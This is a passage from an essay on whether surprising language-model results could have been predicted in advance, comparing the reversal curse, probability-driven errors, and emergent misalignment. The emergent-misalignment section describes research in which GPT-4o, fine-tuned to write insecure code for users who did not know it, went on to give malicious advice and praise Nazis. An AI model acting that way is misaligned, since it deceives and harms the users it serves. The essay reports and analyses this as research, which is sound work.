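The 2024 article does not mention the reversal curse. In its "reversal" task, the model only has to put the words of a prompt in the opposite order. But the 2023 paper is useful evidence about what people could have derived from the objective at the time. The team dates some of its examples to 17 and 20 September, just before the reversal curse paper appeared. The 2023 paper's introduction lists eleven weaknesses that the team traces to how models are trained and built, including sensitivity to wording and difficulty with tasks that depend on meaning. A failure to reverse learned facts is not among them. The nearest entry, "limited compositionality and systematicity", is too general for anyone to derive the reversal curse from it. The team didn't claim that the list was complete, so the omission doesn't prove that nobody could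 have derived the curse. It suggests, though, that the result was not an obvious consequence of next-word prediction.

The three hypotheses don't imply it either. For the invented celebrities whose names came first in training, GPT-3 had to produce a short name in the reverse test instead of a long description. A short name is probably the more likely text, so under the output hypothesis the reverse direction should, if anything, have been easier, but GPT-3 failed completely in that direction.

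For real celebrities, the hypotheses make opposite predictions. If we ask for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, the answer is a very common name, which should help, but the question contains a rare one, which should hurt, as it did with birthdays. GPT-4 did worse in this direction, which someone who knew the result could explain by input probability, but they could also have explained a better result by output probability.

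McCoy and colleagues added in 2024 that other training objectives would probably produce the same effects. Any system that models how often word sequences occur should be sensitive to their probability, and any statistical learner should do better on tasks it has seen more often. Their results therefore support reasoning from what a model was trained on, but they don't test whether it matters that the model reads from left to right, which is what the reversal curse depends on.

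### A later test on a reasoning model

The 2023 paper also recorded an expectation about better models. Step-by-step prompts and a larger model had raised accuracy on ciphers without removing the effects of probability, and the team wrote that such improvements "may not fully overcome" these effects. They later tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). On many tasks o1 did much better than the earlier models, especially on rare variants, but it was still sensitive to output probability. Task frequency mattered less than before, but its effects appeared when the researchers made the tasks harder or counted how many tokens o1 used.

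This agrees with the earlier expectation, though few outcomes would have contradicted a statement about what improvements "may" fail to do. The follow-up also attributes o1's high scores to its training, since a model optimised for reasoning should do well on tasks of this kind. That is reasonable, but anyone who appeals to two objectives can attribute success to one and failure to the other. A firm forecast would require specifying beforehand how much each objective will matter on a given task. o1 dates from 2024, so its scores provide little evidence about current systems.

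### A survey taken before publication

For emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, researchers recorded what other people expected. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws for users who had not asked for them and might not notice. The model then behaved badly on unrelated subjects too, giving malicious advice and sometimes praising the Nazis. Training on the same kind of data without the flaws did not have this effect. When the users in the training data asked for flawed code, for instance for a class on computer security, the bad behaviour mostly disappeared.

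In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who worked on both this study and the reversal curse, said he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted the effect. His team had also run "a little survey" that asked people to predict the result without telling them that the team already had it, and the respondents did not expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post by other researchers who studied the effect, also reports that Betley's team surveyed experts before publishing and that their answers showed the result was highly unexpected. Neither source gives the number of respondents, the exact questions or the spread of answers, so we don't know how surprised people were.

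Keeping the result secret matters because people who know that researchers found something startling can guess that the most startling option is true. Secrecy also rules out hindsight bias. For the reversal curse, we have only an author's recollection that many researchers were surprised.

A survey like this measures how surprising a result was by estimating P(E), the probability that informed people assigned to the result beforehand. Bayes's rule divides by P(E), so if experts had put the result at 10%, it could make a theory at most ten times as probable for someone who shared their view, and only if the theory implied the result with certainty. If they had put it at 50%, it could at most double the theory's probability. A survey can therefore show the most support a result could give a theory, but not whether any particular theory deserves that support.

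Recording expectations first also provides a check on explanations proposed later. Evans suggests that it may be easier for a model to give its assistant a generally bad character than one that is malicious about Python code and decent about everything else, because the second kind is so odd that it would hardly appear in the training text. But he also says that networks can learn very specific, almost memorised behaviours, which would have explained the opposite result, and he stresses that nobody has a full explanation. The respondents could have thought of either argument. Since they didn't expect the result, the argument about character was evidently not compelling beforehand, though it sounds plausible now. Someone who had always expected training to have strange side effects could claim to have predicted this one, but almost any odd result would have fitted that expectation.

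The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. A commenter under *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* objected that the original study's most dramatic figures depended on hand-picked test questions or similar choices. The commenter said the open model Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct gave misaligned answers only 4–5% of the time, including on questions the team had fixed in advance. Evans says researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have since found the effect in other models, and that Anthropic found it in training much closer to its normal practice. How surprised people should have been still depends on whether they pictured a model that misbehaves occasionally or most of the time.

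### The three cases side by side

| | Reversal curse | Embers of Autoregression | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people derived | Failure in reverse, if the model also stores facts one way | Accuracy will depend on the probability of the output, the task and sometimes the input | No known derivation before the result |
| When they recorded an expectation | After the original result, though before several later tests | In the same paper as the first results | In a survey before publication |
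| What the expectation excluded | For the original result, there is no earlier forecast to assess | Mistakes that are equally common on likely and unlikely answers | Respondents did not expect what happened, but their exact answers are unknown |

Of the three cases, the work by McCoy and colleagues best derives its predictions from a theory, but nobody measured whether other researchers would have expected the same results. Researchers' expectations were best recorded for emergent misalignment, which no theory had predicted. A theory would gain the most support from a result that it clearly implied in advance and that most experts thought unlikely, and none of the three cases provides such a result.

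Berglund and colleagues could easily have collected both kinds of evidence in the summer of 2023. Before showing anyone the scores, they could have described the experiment with invented celebrities to the researchers they spoke to, and asked each for the probability that accuracy in reverse would be no better than chance. They could also have asked why, to learn whether those who expected failure were reasoning from the training objective, from one-way storage, or from something else.
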